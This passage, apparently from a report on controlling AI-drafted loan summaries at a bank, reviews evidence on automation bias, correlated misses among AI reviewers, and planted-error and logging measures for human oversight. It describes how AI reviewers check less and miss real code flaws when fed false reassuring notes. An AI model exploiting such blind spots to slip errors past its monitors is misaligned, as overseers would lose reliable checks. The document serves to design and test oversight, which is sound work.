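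All 11 systems missed the same seven errors out of 100. If their misses had been independent, multiplying their miss rates predicts that all of them would have missed only about one error in 6,500. In all seven cases, Litvak had deleted something the paper needed, such as a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Litvak also cites a 2025 test in which models did poorly at identifying deleted text even when given the original document. So a second model with access to the packaging company's accounts might still have missed what Ruth's draft left out.

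The best system cost only about 30 cents per paper, but it made about 51 comments on each one. Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. If a person needs two minutes to deal with each comment, one paper takes an hour and 42 minutes, and that staff time costs far more than the review itself.

False information given to the second model can also weaken its check. Liu and Gao asked models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from another program, some of them false. When the models were falsely told that a safety check was present, they found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. False alarms did much less harm, because the models were more likely to look at the code and dispute them. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Having a model verify each note separately raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring,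 but the gain for another model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Lijo found something similar when he told an AI reviewer that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none. The bank should therefore give a reviewing model the accounts and one claim at a time, without assuring it that the draft is good.

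A firm can use additional AI models to guide its reviewers instead of replacing them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

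This is some of the best evidence for any control, because it comes from professionals and measures whether they coped with wrong advice. The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the test score. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green when it should be red.

### Giving people the means to check

These controls need someone with the time to run them. Le and Kunz's experiments give some support for naming a person who must justify each approval. That person also needs the power to send a draft back. Patrick Hall told American Banker that reviewers are likely to stay engaged if the AI seems to help with their own work and they still have the final sign-off.

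The bank also has to leave time for the checks in people's workloads. The 100 checks in the example take 117 hours a quarter and cost £7,000. If analysts start with the large loans, those checks prevent about £127,000 in expected losses.

A log should record who checked each output and how. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a record of this kind for companies that develop AI. The record would also cover whether AI helped with the review, what defects people found, how serious they were and how long each went unnoticed. To limit the work, companies could collect these details for random samples. Logs can mislead, because software can record that a reviewer had the accounts open for an hour but not whether the reviewer read them.

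Staff are more likely to report errors if they don't expect punishment. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others in aviation, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. A bank could do the same for analysts who find that they approved a faulty summary. Reports will probably increase at first, and if a manager treats that as a decline in quality, staff will soon stop reporting.

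Analysts could also write some summaries without AI. Doing this for ten randomly chosen files a quarter would cost about £200, since writing a summary takes only 20 minutes longer than checking one. The tool could draft summaries of the same ten files, which the analysts wouldn't see, so that the bank could compare the two sets. Analysts would get some practice, and over a few years the bank would learn how often they make errors without the tool. There is little evidence on how much practice analysts need to keep their skills, and ten files shared across a department may be too few.

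### Measuring both failures

The bank needs only a few measures to see whether its staff rely on the tool too much or too little.

| Measure | How to get it | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Plant known errors in drafts | Low | Doesn't show it |
| Sound drafts rejected | Have a second analyst read a random sample of discarded drafts | Doesn't show it | High |
| Errors in approved summaries | Recheck a random sample against the accounts | Nearly as many as in the raw drafts | Doesn't show it |
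| Changes of mind | Record the analyst's own figure, the draft's figure and the final one | Right figures replaced by the draft's wrong ones | Wrong figures kept although the draft was right |

The last measure comes from experiments like the one by Bo and colleagues, and works only where analysts give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Unlike the other measures, it shows both failures at once and doesn't need planted errors, but someone has to establish the right figure afterwards.

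The bank should look at the first two measures together, because an analyst can get a perfect score on either without reading the drafts. Daniel rejects everything, so he would catch every planted error but also reject every sound draft. In a bad week Ruth signs everything, so she would reject no sound drafts but miss every planted error. The bank should also look at each pattern of work separately. If it averaged the two analysts' results, it would report catch and rejection rates of 50 per cent, which describe neither of them.
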